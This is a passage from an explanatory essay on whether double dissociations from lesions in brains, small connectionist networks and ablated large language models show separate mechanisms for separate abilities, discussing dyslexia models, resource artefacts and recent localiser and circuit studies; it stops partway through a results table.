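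Biological evidence can help because researchers did not choose it to make a network fit. In 2016, Aswin Sekar, Steven McCarroll and colleagues traced part of the strongest common genetic association with schizophrenia to C4, a gene known for its role in the immune system. Variants that lead the brain to produce more of one form of the C4 protein are associated with a higher risk, and in mice the gene helps remove synapses during development. These findings make excessive pruning more plausible as a contributing cause than it was when Hoffman and Dobscha proposed it. Their model came first, so they could not have adjusted it to fit the findings.

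The variants don't show that pruning causes voices in the way the speech network suggests, because they raise the risk of schizophrenia only modestly and don't predict which symptoms a person will have. The DISCERN team also expected pruning to fit best, but hyperlearning fit better. The two results needn't contradict each other, since the genetic one concerns the risk of the illness and the DISCERN one concerns a pattern of mistakes in retelling stories. Pruning now has better biological support than hyperlearning, but a patient could well have both.

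### Experiments on which the rivals disagree

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) looks for a solution to this problem in research on learned helplessness. Animals given electric shocks they cannot control often fail to escape later shocks, even when they could. For decades, the usual explanation was that the animals had learned that nothing they did made a difference. On another account, passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and animals that can control the shock learn that they can, which suppresses the passivity. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in all the ordinary shock experiments.

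The two accounts make different predictions about an animal that has control while the part of its prefrontal cortex that would suppress passivity is switched off. Researchers silenced this region in rats while the rats ended their shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but the next day, in a new escape task, they were as passive as rats that had never had any control. The second account predicts this result, which more shock experiments of the old kind could not have provided.

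Schulz and Scheuber checked 43 studies of machines, most of which describe the machines in psychiatric terms, for evidence of this sort. Only three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive. One of the three was the GPT-2 study, and in their assessment its results matched neither account alone. Two language models classified the studies for the audit and agreed on 41 of the 43. The GPT-2 study was one of the two on which they disagreed.

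Schulz and Scheuber also warn that a language model's training data includes a great deal about mental illness. If a researcher describes an illness to the model, or asks it to play a patient, it may give typical answers simply because they are typical. Changing its temperature avoids this problem, since the prompt stays the same and any difference in the output must come from the change. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead describes training a language model to make maladaptive choices consistently, to find out whether its unprompted language then changes too. This tests how far the effects of such training spread, but it can't reveal what causes the choices in people, because the researchers trained them into the model. The study also doesn't target thought disorder.

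An experiment could help distinguish between the two faults in GPT-2. If the opening phrase were added to the model's input at every step, the version with a short memory should drift much less, because the topic would always be in its input. The version with a high temperature should hardly change, because it drifted even though the opening phrase was already in its input. A similar test with patients would ask them to talk about a topic, with and without a card in front of them showing it, and compare how far they drift. A large improvement with the card would support the memory account, provided that the card helped patients more than it helped healthy people.

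## Does a double dissociation show two separate mechanisms?

From the late 1970s, modellers found double dissociations in damaged networks that seemed to have only one mechanism. Several turned out to be accidents of very small networks, but not all did. Many neuropsychologists had thought that only separate mechanisms could produce a double dissociation, because it is hard to see how damage to a single mechanism could cause two opposite deficits. If they were right, a double dissociation would be the most useful kind of evidence when several explanations fit the same symptoms, a result that only one of them allows.

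### The case for two mechanisms

The standard example of a double dissociation comes from reading aloud. Regular English words such as MINT follow the usual rules for pronouncing their spelling, and irregular words such as PINT break them. People can also read invented words such as SLINT. Bullinaria cites two patients with opposite difficulties. KT read all regular and invented words correctly but only 47 per cent of irregular ones, which is called surface dyslexia. WB read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones, which is called phonological dyslexia.

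A two-route theory easily explains both patients. One route looks up the pronunciation of a whole word that the reader knows, and the other converts letters into sounds by rule. The rules get PINT wrong, and SLINT has no entry to look up, so each route handles words that the other can't. If KT had lost the look-up route, the rules would still work for MINT and SLINT but would make PINT rhyme with MINT, a mistake typical of surface dyslexia. WB would have lost the rules and kept the look-up route.

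Differences in difficulty can't explain both patients. If KT failed on irregular words only because they are the hardest to read, WB should have found them harder than invented words too. So if brain damage only takes things away, and KT and WB read the same way before their injuries, reading irregular words must require something that reading invented words doesn't, and vice versa.

Bullinaria and Chater (1993) point out in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* that even if the inference from a double dissociation to separate mechanisms is valid, it shows only that each task uses some part that the other does not. The two tasks could share everything else.

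### One shared resource

Some apparent double dissociations don't even show that much. Suppose two patients have these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 80% | 95% |
| Patient B | 30% | 5% |

A is better at task 2 than at task 1, and B is better at task 1 than at task 2. But both patients could have damage to the same system, differing only in how much of it is left. Let r be the percentage of some shared resource that survives, such as the number of working units in a network. Suppose the score on task 1 is simply r, while task 2 withstands mild damage and then collapses:

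score on task 2 = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.118(r − 55)))

A patient with 80 per cent of the resource scores 80 on task 1 and 95 on task 2, while a patient with 30 per cent scores 30 and 5. These scores, shown in the table, come from one system with two degrees of damage. The psychologist Tim Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact. Bullinaria gives a published example, a 1998 model by Joseph Devlin and colleagues of patients who lose their knowledge of either natural or man-made things. As the damage to that network increased, the category with the worse scores changed.

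We can detect the artefact by comparing the patients on each task instead of the tasks within each patient. Patient A does better than B on both tasks, as we would expect if A has more of the resource. A single resource can't explain a crossover, in which A is better at one task and B at the other, as long as having more of it never makes either task harder.

KT and WB pass this test. KT was far better at invented words, and WB was presumably far better at irregular ones, having read 90 per cent of all real words. Researchers sometimes require instead that each patient score in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. As Davies explains, this doesn't solve the problem, because if the normal range starts at 90, a score of 89 counts as impaired and 91 as normal, although the two patients hardly differ.

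A crossover still doesn't show that two tasks depend on separate systems. In *How Much Can We Learn From Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines a scientist who knows nothing of anatomy and studies digestion through allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. The scientist might infer that the body digests prawns and peanuts with separate systems, when it uses nearly all of the same system for both.

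Two tasks can doubly dissociate even if neither uses a part that the other doesn't. In another of Chater's examples, one athlete has blisters from throwing the javelin and another has blisters from putting the shot. Both events use the whole hand but put different amounts of pressure on each part of it, so each athlete can still do the other's event fairly well.

In Chater's last example, someone who hurts their right hand can't write on a blackboard but can pick fruit with their left. Someone who hurts their legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. Healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks, so the double dissociation arises only because each injury leaves another way to do one task but not the other. A patient's preserved ability may likewise depend on a method they rarely used before the injury.

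### Plotting one task against the other

Comparing patients on each task works only if more of the resource never does harm. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network for which this is false. It draws two shapes by repeatedly calculating

xₙ₊₁ = λxₙ(1 − xₙ₋₁)

and plotting each value against the one before. If λ is below 2 the points form a spiral, and if it is above 2 they form a loop. The network uses a λ of 1.95 to draw spirals and 2.05 to draw loops. Ganis and Chater spread each quantity in the equation over a group of units, so no single unit matters much.

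A lesion that mostly removes excitatory connections might multiply λ by 0.95. The setting for loops then falls to about 1.95, so the network draws a spiral when it should draw a loop, but it can still draw spirals. A lesion that mostly removes inhibitory connections might multiply λ by 1.05, so the network can no longer draw spirals but can still draw loops. The two lesions produce a complete crossover, even though every unit contributes to both drawings and the lesions only change λ in opposite directions.

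Something similar may happen in reading. Sibley and Kello, in *Surface and Phonological Dyslexia*, reproduced the main features of both disorders in networks without separate parts for looking up words and applying rules. As Davies describes this line of work, the modellers changed the gain of the hidden units, the setting that Cohen and Servan-Schreiber lowered in their models of schizophrenia. Low gain made the network better at new items than at exceptions, as KT was, and high gain produced the reverse pattern, as seen in WB. It is less clear that an injury would ever raise the gain.

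Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter test that allows for such cases. The test plots each patient, or each lesioned network, as a point, with the score on task 1 on one axis and the score on task 2 on the other. If both scores depend on a single quantity, and each score only rises or only falls as that quantity increases, the points must lie on a curve that always goes up or always goes down. A reversed association is a set of points that no such curve can fit, because both scores change in the same direction between one pair of points and in opposite directions between another pair.

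Suppose three lesions leave scores of (20, 20), (60, 70) and (80, 40) on tasks 1 and 2. Both scores rise from the first lesion to the second, but from the second to the third, the score on task 1 rises while the score on task 2 falls. No single quantity of the kind described can produce all three pairs of scores. KT, WB and a healthy reader also form a reversed association. The healthy reader does better than WB on both invented and irregular words, while KT does better than WB on invented words but worse on irregular ones.

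The test assumes that each score changes in only one direction as a setting increases. This assumption can easily fail in a trained network, because the network usually works best at the setting it had during training. If both raising and lowering the gain make reading worse, the reading score rises and then falls as the gain increases, and changing the gain alone can produce a reversed association.

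Even when the assumption holds, a reversed association says less than Dunn and Kirsner thought. They held that it requires two independent processes. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, give a counterexample in which one process, p₂, depends entirely on another, p₁:

p₂ = −p₁²

Suppose two processes have values p₁ and p₂, where p₂ = −p₁². If the score on task 1 is their sum, p₁ − p₁², it rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on task 2 simply rises with p₁, plotting task 1 against task 2 gives a hump. This is a reversed association, even though p₁ alone determines both scores. Kadlec and van Rooij argue that there are still two processes, since p₁ and p₂ are different. But it would be a mistake to infer that an injury could affect one and spare the other, because p₂ depends entirely on p₁.

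### Abstract and concrete words

The best-known network with a double dissociation reads words by way of their meanings. The patient PW, who had deep dyslexia, read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones, which is the usual pattern in that disorder. Another patient, CAV, showed the reverse, reading 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. The obvious inference from this crossover is that the brain has separate stores for the two kinds of word.

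Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a similar double dissociation in one of the networks he had built with Shallice. The network had learned to pronounce 40 words by turning letters into features of meaning and then into sounds. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones, but all the words used the same units and connections. When the network lost 20 per cent of its connections from the letters to the hidden units, it read abstract words much worse than concrete ones. When it instead lost 70 per cent of its connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read concrete words worse than abstract ones.

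This happens because the direct pathway and the clean-up loop contribute differently to concrete and abstract words. A concrete word has many features that often occur together, so the network learns a strong attractor for it, and the loop can correct quite a poor first pattern from the direct pathway. An abstract word gets less help from the loop and needs a better first pattern. Damage to the direct pathway therefore mainly harms abstract words, while damage to the loop removes the support that concrete words rely on.

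One part of this network makes a first guess and another part refines it. A neuropsychologist who tested two damaged copies of the network might conclude instead that it has one store for concrete words and another for abstract words. The double dissociation shows that the two parts differ in some way, but not what the difference is.

Plaut also looked at how much the results varied among lesions of the same kind and severity, and concluded that the variation raises doubts about single-patient studies. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (2024), Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson report that in Plaut's experiments, lesions at either site could cause either deficit, although each site had its usual one. So a researcher who saw only one unusual lesion could be wrong about both the site of the damage and its normal effect. CAV might be this kind of exception. The advantage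 for food words in Hinton and Shallice's network was a related problem, but that result depended on one network's training.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network, with letter units connected directly to meaning units and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten networks from different starting points and made ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients. They then randomly removed 10 to 80 per cent of one set of connections. Damage to the connections from the letters usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks did worse on concrete words. When damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed one kind of word disproportionately, it was always concrete words.

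Their criterion for a double dissociation was generous. They measured how far the network's pattern of meaning was from the correct one, and counted a network as having a deficit for whichever kind of word had the greater average distance. Two networks with tiny differences in opposite directions would therefore form a double dissociation. The measure is also biased towards concrete deficits. Concrete words have more features than abstract ones, so a network that produced no features would be further from the meaning of a concrete word. This bias could explain part of the result for damage among the meaning units, but not the more common abstract deficits after damage to the connections from the letters.

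### How rare are the extreme cases?

Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that double dissociations in a network with a single route are just the two ends of a bell curve. Most random lesions affect two tasks about as expected, but by chance a few are much worse for the first task and a few for the second.

In a later experiment that Davies describes, Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained one network to form the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs, 122 of them irregular. They then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a different random 1 per cent of the connections. They counted a task as intact if a copy kept at least 95 per cent of the network's original performance, and as impaired if it kept no more than 50 per cent. Regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired in 126 copies, while only one copy had the opposite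 pattern.

If we picked two of these copies at random, the chance that they would form a double dissociation is

2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720)

or about 1.3 in a million. Davies uses this figure as an estimate of how probable a double dissociation is if there is only one route. If it were the right figure, even a modest chance of the same result with two routes would count heavily in favour of two.

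However, neuropsychologists see many patients and publish the most striking cases, rather than picking two at random. Going by the frequencies in the experiment, someone who examined 1,000 patients would have about a 7 per cent chance of finding at least one of each kind. That is still fairly low, but it is more than 50,000 times higher than the 1.3 in a million chance for two random patients. The opposite pattern occurred only once in the experiment, so the estimate of its frequency is rough. The same problem arises when someone searches a large language model for its most selective ablations.

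The relative frequency of the two deficits may be more useful than the fact that both occur. In the single-route model, one deficit was over a hundred times more common than the other. Plunkett and Bandelow suggest that the frequencies should be more even with two separate routes, though this also depends on how vulnerable each route is to damage. To use this evidence, neuropsychologists would need to report how many patients they examined, including those with unremarkable results.

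### When one unit matters too much

A simpler weakness of the earliest demonstrations was that their networks were tiny. Charles Wood (1978) trained a network to remember two patterns that differed in the activity of only two units. Removing each of these units mainly damaged the memory of a different pattern. The memories were spread over all the connections, but these two units were especially important because only they distinguished the patterns.

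Shallice objected that in a brain with millions of neurons, no single neuron is likely to matter much. He argued that a network counts against the usual inference only if each unit has just a small influence on the output and the researcher does not pick the lesion by an elaborate procedure designed to give the desired result.

Bullinaria and Chater tested small networks systematically. A typical one had eight inputs, 16 hidden units and eight outputs. It had to copy a string of eight ones and zeros, but reverse the last three digits if the string began with 1111 or 0000. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. The table shows the errors after some of the lesions that caused the strongest dissociations.

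| Damage | Errors on regular strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cutting one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cutting a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Scaling all the weights | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The two lesions, each to a single connection, form a convincing double dissociation. Yet Bullinaria and Chater say that such influential units and connections performed no identifiable function on their own. The network had about twice as many hidden units as it needed, but that was still too few to prevent damage to one connection from changing its answers to a large share of the strings.

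They also found that ordinary statistical tests are unreliable here. They gave 10,000 networks random weights, so that none had learned anything, and compared the errors on the two kinds of string. A difference that should occur by chance in 1 per cent of cases occurred in 8 per cent. This is probably because the test treats each string as separate evidence, while a single faulty weight can affect many strings.

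In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater reported that these double dissociations disappear as networks become larger. The exceptions remain more vulnerable than the regular items, so what is left is a single dissociation. Removing units, cutting connections, scaling the weights and adding noise to them all had much the same effect. In his later chapter, Bullinaria explains why size matters by looking at how much each hidden unit contributes to an output unit. Hidden unit j contributes wᵢⱼaⱼ to output unit i, and the contribution ratio is the share this makes up of that unit's total input:

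C = wᵢⱼaⱼ / Σₖ wᵢₖaₖ

Suppose an output unit needs a total input of at least 2.2 to count as on, which corresponds to an activity of about 0.9. In a small network, three contributions of 9, −7 and 2 give a total of 4. The largest is 2.25 times the total, and losing it lowers the total to −5, which switches the unit off. In a large network, a total of 4 might come from a hundred contributions, each between −0.3 and 0.3. Losing any one of them leaves a total of at least 3.7, and it takes many losses to cause an error.

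Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units that had learned the same task. Many contributions were larger than their total in the network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in the one with 100. A network seems to need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid such accidents. When this is impractical, Bullinaria suggests multiplying all the weights by a constant below 1, because in a large network this has the same average effect as removing a fraction of the connections at random.

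The remaining single dissociation follows from how networks learn. The weight changes for regular items mostly reinforce one another, so the network learns these items sooner than irregular ones. By the end of training, the total inputs for regular items are further past the threshold than those for irregular items, so it takes more damage to bring them back across it.

Ganis and Chater's drawing network shows that size alone doesn't prevent double dissociations. No single unit in it has much influence, yet quite ordinary lesions can produce a double dissociation. This happens because a small change in λ has opposite effects on the network's two tasks, whereas in Bullinaria and Chater's larger networks, every kind of damage they tried hurt both regular and irregular items.

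### Regular words and frequent words

Virginia Marchman (1993) trained a network to turn English verbs into the past tense. Damaging the network made it worse at regular verbs but barely affected irregular ones. This seemed to contradict the rule that regular items withstand damage better.

Bullinaria points out that Marchman presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones during training. Frequent practice also makes an item more resistant to damage, so the irregular verbs may have survived because they were frequent. To test this, he trained a network with 100 hidden units on regular and irregular items, presenting some 20 times as often as others. At equal frequency, the regular items survived damage better. But frequent irregular items could survive better than rare regular ones, as in Marchman's network.

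The effects of frequency and regularity weaken at different rates as damage increases. Bullinaria's network did better on frequent irregular items than on rare regular ones after mild damage, but worse after severe damage. This is a resource artefact, because the mildly damaged network did better than the severely damaged one on both kinds of item.

He then looked for a true crossover. He trained networks on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, varying how often the irregular ones appeared, and damaged them by removing either hidden units or connections. When each irregular item appeared about 30 times as often as each regular one, both kinds of damage first harmed mostly regular items and later mostly irregular ones, but at different rates. To use invented scores, removing a few hidden units might leave 55 per cent of regular items and 85 per cent of irregular ones correct, while removing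 many connections might leave 65 and 40 per cent. The first network is better at irregular items and the second at regular ones, so they form a crossover, even though no part of the network is used for only one kind of item.

Bullinaria therefore qualified the 1995 conclusion. A large network without separate parts can produce a true double dissociation, but only with two kinds of damage and a careful balance between two influences, such as regularity and frequency. Language may provide this balance naturally, because rare irregular words tend to become regular or fall out of use, so the irregular words that survive are mostly frequent ones. Bullinaria leaves open whether this explains any particular pair of patients.

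It would be difficult to rule out in real patients, because nobody knows exactly how often they had met each word before their injuries. Recovery makes this harder still, because a network retrained after damage relearns some items faster than others, which can strengthen, remove or even reverse a dissociation.

Opposite deficits can also arise when only one comes from damage to the network. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan modelled children with language disorders. An undamaged network learned all its regular and irregular past tenses. When they removed 80 per cent of its connections before training, it ended up with 75 per cent of regular forms and 22 per cent of irregular ones correct. When they instead left the network intact but omitted the regular ending 60 per cent of the time, as though the child often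 failed to hear the "d" in "loved", it got 38 per cent of regular and 97 per cent of irregular forms right. McClelland and Lupyan concede that real hearing problems would affect some irregular forms too, so the actual contrast should be smaller.

### How much of the dispute is about the word "module"?

Bullinaria denies that Plaut's result conflicts with his own. In *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, he accepts that Plaut's two lesion sites are not modules in the conventional sense, but says that damaging them has opposite effects because the two kinds of word depend on them to different degrees. His conclusion about large networks concerned damage spread over a single set of hidden units, whereas Plaut damaged two sites with different functions.

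Whether Plaut's network counts as modular depends on the definition. Plaut meant encapsulated components that each perform a particular cognitive function, and his network has none for concrete or abstract words. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined modules as innate, hard-wired and closed to most outside information, which also excludes the network's direct pathway and clean-up loop. Max Coltheart's definition requires none of Fodor's three properties. The two pathways arguably do qualify in the looser sense common in cognitive neuropsychology, since an injury could damage one without the other. Bullinaria suggests that modellers avoid the word and describe what their networks do.

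That would settle most of the disagreement, but not the part about variation between lesions. If damage to the same pathway sometimes harms concrete words more and sometimes abstract ones, calling the pathway a module doesn't resolve it. Bullinaria's own work suggests that individual connections may have mattered too much in Plaut's network, because by his account each hidden layer and each clean-up layer had only ten units. The network of Malharin and colleagues has a similar weakness, because each word switches on only three or four letter units. Repeating both experiments with many more units per layer would test this explanation. If the exceptional lesions disappeared, the difference between the two pathways would remain, but the warning about single patients would lose much of its support from these networks.

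### An inference to the best explanation

None of these networks would matter much to someone who never took a double dissociation as proof. Davies argues that few cognitive neuropsychologists did, though Shallice complained in 1988 that people had begun to treat the inference as almost a matter of logic. On Davies's view, a double dissociation supports separate modules in the same way that any evidence supports a theory, by being more probable if that theory is true than if its rivals are. He expresses this with Bayes' theorem, where T₂ is a theory with two routes, T₁ a theory with one, and D the double dissociation:

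P(T₂ | D) / P(T₁ | D) = [P(D | T₂) / P(D | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

Suppose other evidence makes a single route 20 times as probable as two, and the double dissociation is five times as probable if there are two routes as if there is one. The double dissociation is then good evidence for two routes, but a single route is still four times as probable.

Davies thinks the networks contribute mainly by adding serious rival explanations. When psychologists had only box-and-arrow diagrams, a diagram with separate boxes for the two tasks had hardly any competition. For reading aloud, it now competes with the triangle model, a trained network that also has two routes from print to speech, one direct and one through meaning. But the model's direct route can read regular, irregular and invented words. On this account, surface dyslexia occurs when a reader who had relied on meaning to read some irregular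 words can no longer do so.

The two theories disagree about patients whose knowledge of meaning is damaged but who still read irregular words normally. Coltheart takes these patients as evidence against the triangle model. Its supporters reply that these patients relied less on meaning to read before they fell ill. Coltheart considers this circular, because usually the only evidence of how a patient used to read is the pattern of reading that the theory is supposed to explain. The complaint is fair, but researchers could in principle answer it by measuring how much healthy people rely on meaning and retesting those who later fall ill.

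The site of the injury mattered to Teuber, and Plunkett and Bandelow accept that separate sites make separate mechanisms more plausible. But damage to different sites in Plaut's network produced opposite deficits, even though the network had no separate store for either kind of word. Different sites are good evidence that two parts do different work, but finding out what each part does takes other experiments.

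Chater is sceptical of the general inference, but thinks that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. WB's reading is an example. Single-route networks damaged in the usual ways readily make KT's kind of mistake, but Bullinaria found that they don't lose the ability to read invented words while still reading real ones. Explaining WB therefore requires either a second route or an unusual fault, such as the increased gain in Sibley and Kello's work. WB's scores create this difficulty without any comparison with KT.

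## Has ablation shown that large models have separate parts for separate abilities?

Since 2025, several groups have reported that ablating a small part of a large model removes one ability and leaves others intact. The work on small networks suggests four checks for such claims. The two tasks should be about equally difficult for the intact model, and researchers should measure performance on both at several severities of damage. One ablation should impair the first task more and another should impair the second more, to rule out the possibility that one task simply needs more of the model's capacity. The result should also hold in other models, which Hinton and Shallice's advantage for food words did not.

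### Units that respond to sentences

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localiser, a short experiment that compares brain activity in two conditions. People read sentences and strings of invented words, and the areas that respond more to sentences count as the language network. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave ten language models the same kind of material, 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. Their units were the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer, about 131,000 of them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each unit they calculated

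t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are its average activity for sentences and non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. They ablated the units with the highest t and, for comparison, three random sets of the same size. The table shows the scores of two models on SyntaxGym, a test of grammar.

| Units ablated | Gemma-2B, language units | Gemma-2B, random units | Llama-3.1-8B, language units | Llama-3.1-8B, random units |
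|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| 0.125% | 38.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| 0.5% | 26.0 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 79.9 |
| 1% | 25.5 | 65.9 | 54.1 | 79.1 |

In Gemma-2B, 0.125 per cent of the units is only 46. These units clearly matter far more than most, but perhaps not specifically for language. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that language models contain a few outlier units, up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer. Just rounding their values can ruin a model's output. If the localiser selected some of these outliers, setting them to zero would damage everything the model does.

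The formula gives some protection, because a unit that is 20 times as active also varies 20 times as much, so t is unchanged. But outliers can still get onto the list, and small random sets would nearly always miss them. If five of Gemma-2B's 36,864 units were indispensable, a random set of 46 would include at least one less than 1 per cent of the time.

The random results for Gemma-2B hint that such units exist. With 1 per cent of units ablated, the average over three random sets drops to 65.9. If two of the sets scored about 79.5, as the smaller random sets did, the third must have scored about 39, almost the same as the score after the smallest language lesion. The same calculation for BLiMP, another grammar test, gives 55, compared with 56 after that lesion. The individual scores would show whether one set included a crucial unit, which an average can't prove. A fairer control would ablate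 random units that are normally about as active as the language units.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also don't report an ability that survived the ablation, to compare with the one that was lost. They write that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task presented in words. People with severe aphasia, by contrast, can often still calculate and reason. The language units responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, but a unit's activity doesn't show which abilities depend on it. One could test whether arithmetic survives by ablating the language units and giving the model sums written without words, such as 151 + 192.

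### Localisers for reasoning and for other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried the same method on two other abilities. For demanding reasoning, they looked for units that respond more to hard sums than to easy ones. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, they compared units' responses to ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs and records. They found evidence of specialised reasoning units in three of ten models and of specialised theory-of-mind units in four.

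Some of the models did so poorly at mathematics before any damage that they could hardly have shown a deficit in reasoning. On a test with four choices per question, where guessing gives 25 per cent, the intact Falcon-7B scored 24.8 per cent. Llama-2-13B, one of the three apparent successes, fell only from 29.4 to 25.5 per cent. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating the reasoning units lowered the score from 48.8 to between 39 and 40 per cent, and so did ablating random units.

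Some of the same researchers ran a larger follow-up on 11 language models and five vision-language models (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*). Ablating the units that the localisers ranked highest did not do significantly more harm than ablating random units or the lowest-ranked ones. On one mathematics test, ablating the lowest-ranked units did the most harm. Ablating the units from the mathematics localiser also impaired theory of mind more than ablating the units from the theory-of-mind localiser did.

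This counts against these localisers, but it doesn't show that the models lack specialised parts. Ten stories per condition may be too few to find the right units, and Jamaa and colleagues looked only at the output of each layer, which combines the work of many components.

### Units that respond to written words

A localiser for written words gave better results. In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied developmental dyslexia, a difficulty in learning to read that, unlike acquired dyslexia, doesn't follow an injury. People with it often have unusually low activity in the visual word form area, a brain region that specialises in recognising written words.

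The researchers showed the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B pictures of words, scrambled words, faces and objects, and ranked the units in its feed-forward layers by how strongly they preferred words. They set more and more of the top-ranked units to zero until the model's accuracy at telling real words from invented ones fell below 65 per cent, their threshold for dyslexia. They reached that threshold after zeroing 6.89 per cent of the units. They then tested the model on new words, on visual puzzles called Raven's matrices, and on choosing the picture that matches a sentence.

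| Task | Change after ablating word-selective units | Change after ablating random units in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Real or invented word | −32% | −21% |
| Visual puzzles | No significant change | −21% |
| Matching a sentence to a picture | +10% | −13% |

Random damage reduced reading performance two-thirds as much as targeted damage did, so the fall in reading alone is not very informative. The crossover between the two lesions is more informative, because the model without its word-selective units was worse at reading than the randomly damaged one but better at the puzzles. The random lesion also shows that the puzzles weren't too easy for damage to affect.

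However, the puzzle test had only 12 items, all from the easy section. The 20 repetitions that Honarmand and colleagues averaged used different samples of localiser pictures but the same trained model and puzzles, so the statistics can't show whether the result would hold for other puzzles. Molmo-72B and Pixtral-12B also became worse at reading with no significant change on the puzzles, but a 12-item test could easily miss a modest decline.

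The researchers also chose the feed-forward layers because damage there selectively impaired reading. When they ablated word-selective units in the vision encoder or the attention layers, performance fell more on the puzzles than on reading. The same localiser had identified all of these units, so a preference for written words is a poor guide to whether a unit matters especially for reading.

The damaged model only partly resembles dyslexic readers. The lesion lowered its accuracy by 8 per cent on items that are confusing because of their sound, such as "beaf", but had no significant effect on items with swapped letters, such as "golve". The dyslexic readers in the comparison data did worse on both kinds, by 9 per cent on the first and 6 per cent on the second. Some of the model's wrong answers were also blank or gibberish rather than ordinary misreadings. But the damaged model read better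 in fonts such as OpenDyslexic and Comic Sans, while the intact model did equally well in every font. Honarmand and colleagues had deliberately lowered the reading score but had not used fonts to choose the lesion, so the font effect is better evidence of a resemblance.

### Does grammar have its own circuit?

An ablation can show that a model needs a part for a task, but not that the part can do the task alone. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, where a circuit is the smallest part of a model that still does a task nearly as well as the whole model when everything outside it is resample-ablated. They required each circuit to keep at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

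They wanted to test a distinction that *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) draws between formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, and functional competence, which is using language for things such as reasoning and recalling facts. One of the formal tasks was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The functional tasks included naming a country's capital and keeping track of which object is in which box.

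If grammar and word knowledge had a network of their own, the circuits for these formal tasks would share many connections with one another and few with the circuits for functional tasks, such as geography. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. Across five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with functional tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task.

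They also tested whether the circuit for one task could do another. Let m be the whole model's score on the second task, m₀ its score when every part gets activity from a contrasting input, and m_C its score when only the circuit works normally. The share of performance that the circuit restores is

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between the two groups. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could do them, all the formal tasks ended up in the same group. The division was clearer when they looked at whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

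These shares are still small. If the intact model scores the correct verb 0.8 higher than the wrong one, and the fully ablated model scores it 0.8 lower, a circuit that restores 0.11 of the lost performance would still score the correct verb about 0.62 lower. So the circuit for one grammatical task usually can't do another, even if it comes closer than a circuit for recalling facts does.

### Damage in both directions

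Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, have the strongest evidence so far. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, meaning a hidden unit in a feed-forward layer, they estimated

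importance = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂L/∂z

where z_original and z_alternative are the neuron's activity on the two problems and ∂L/∂z is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that activity. They took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with activity from the alternative problem, and measured accuracy on each of the other tasks.

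| Neurons ablated | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

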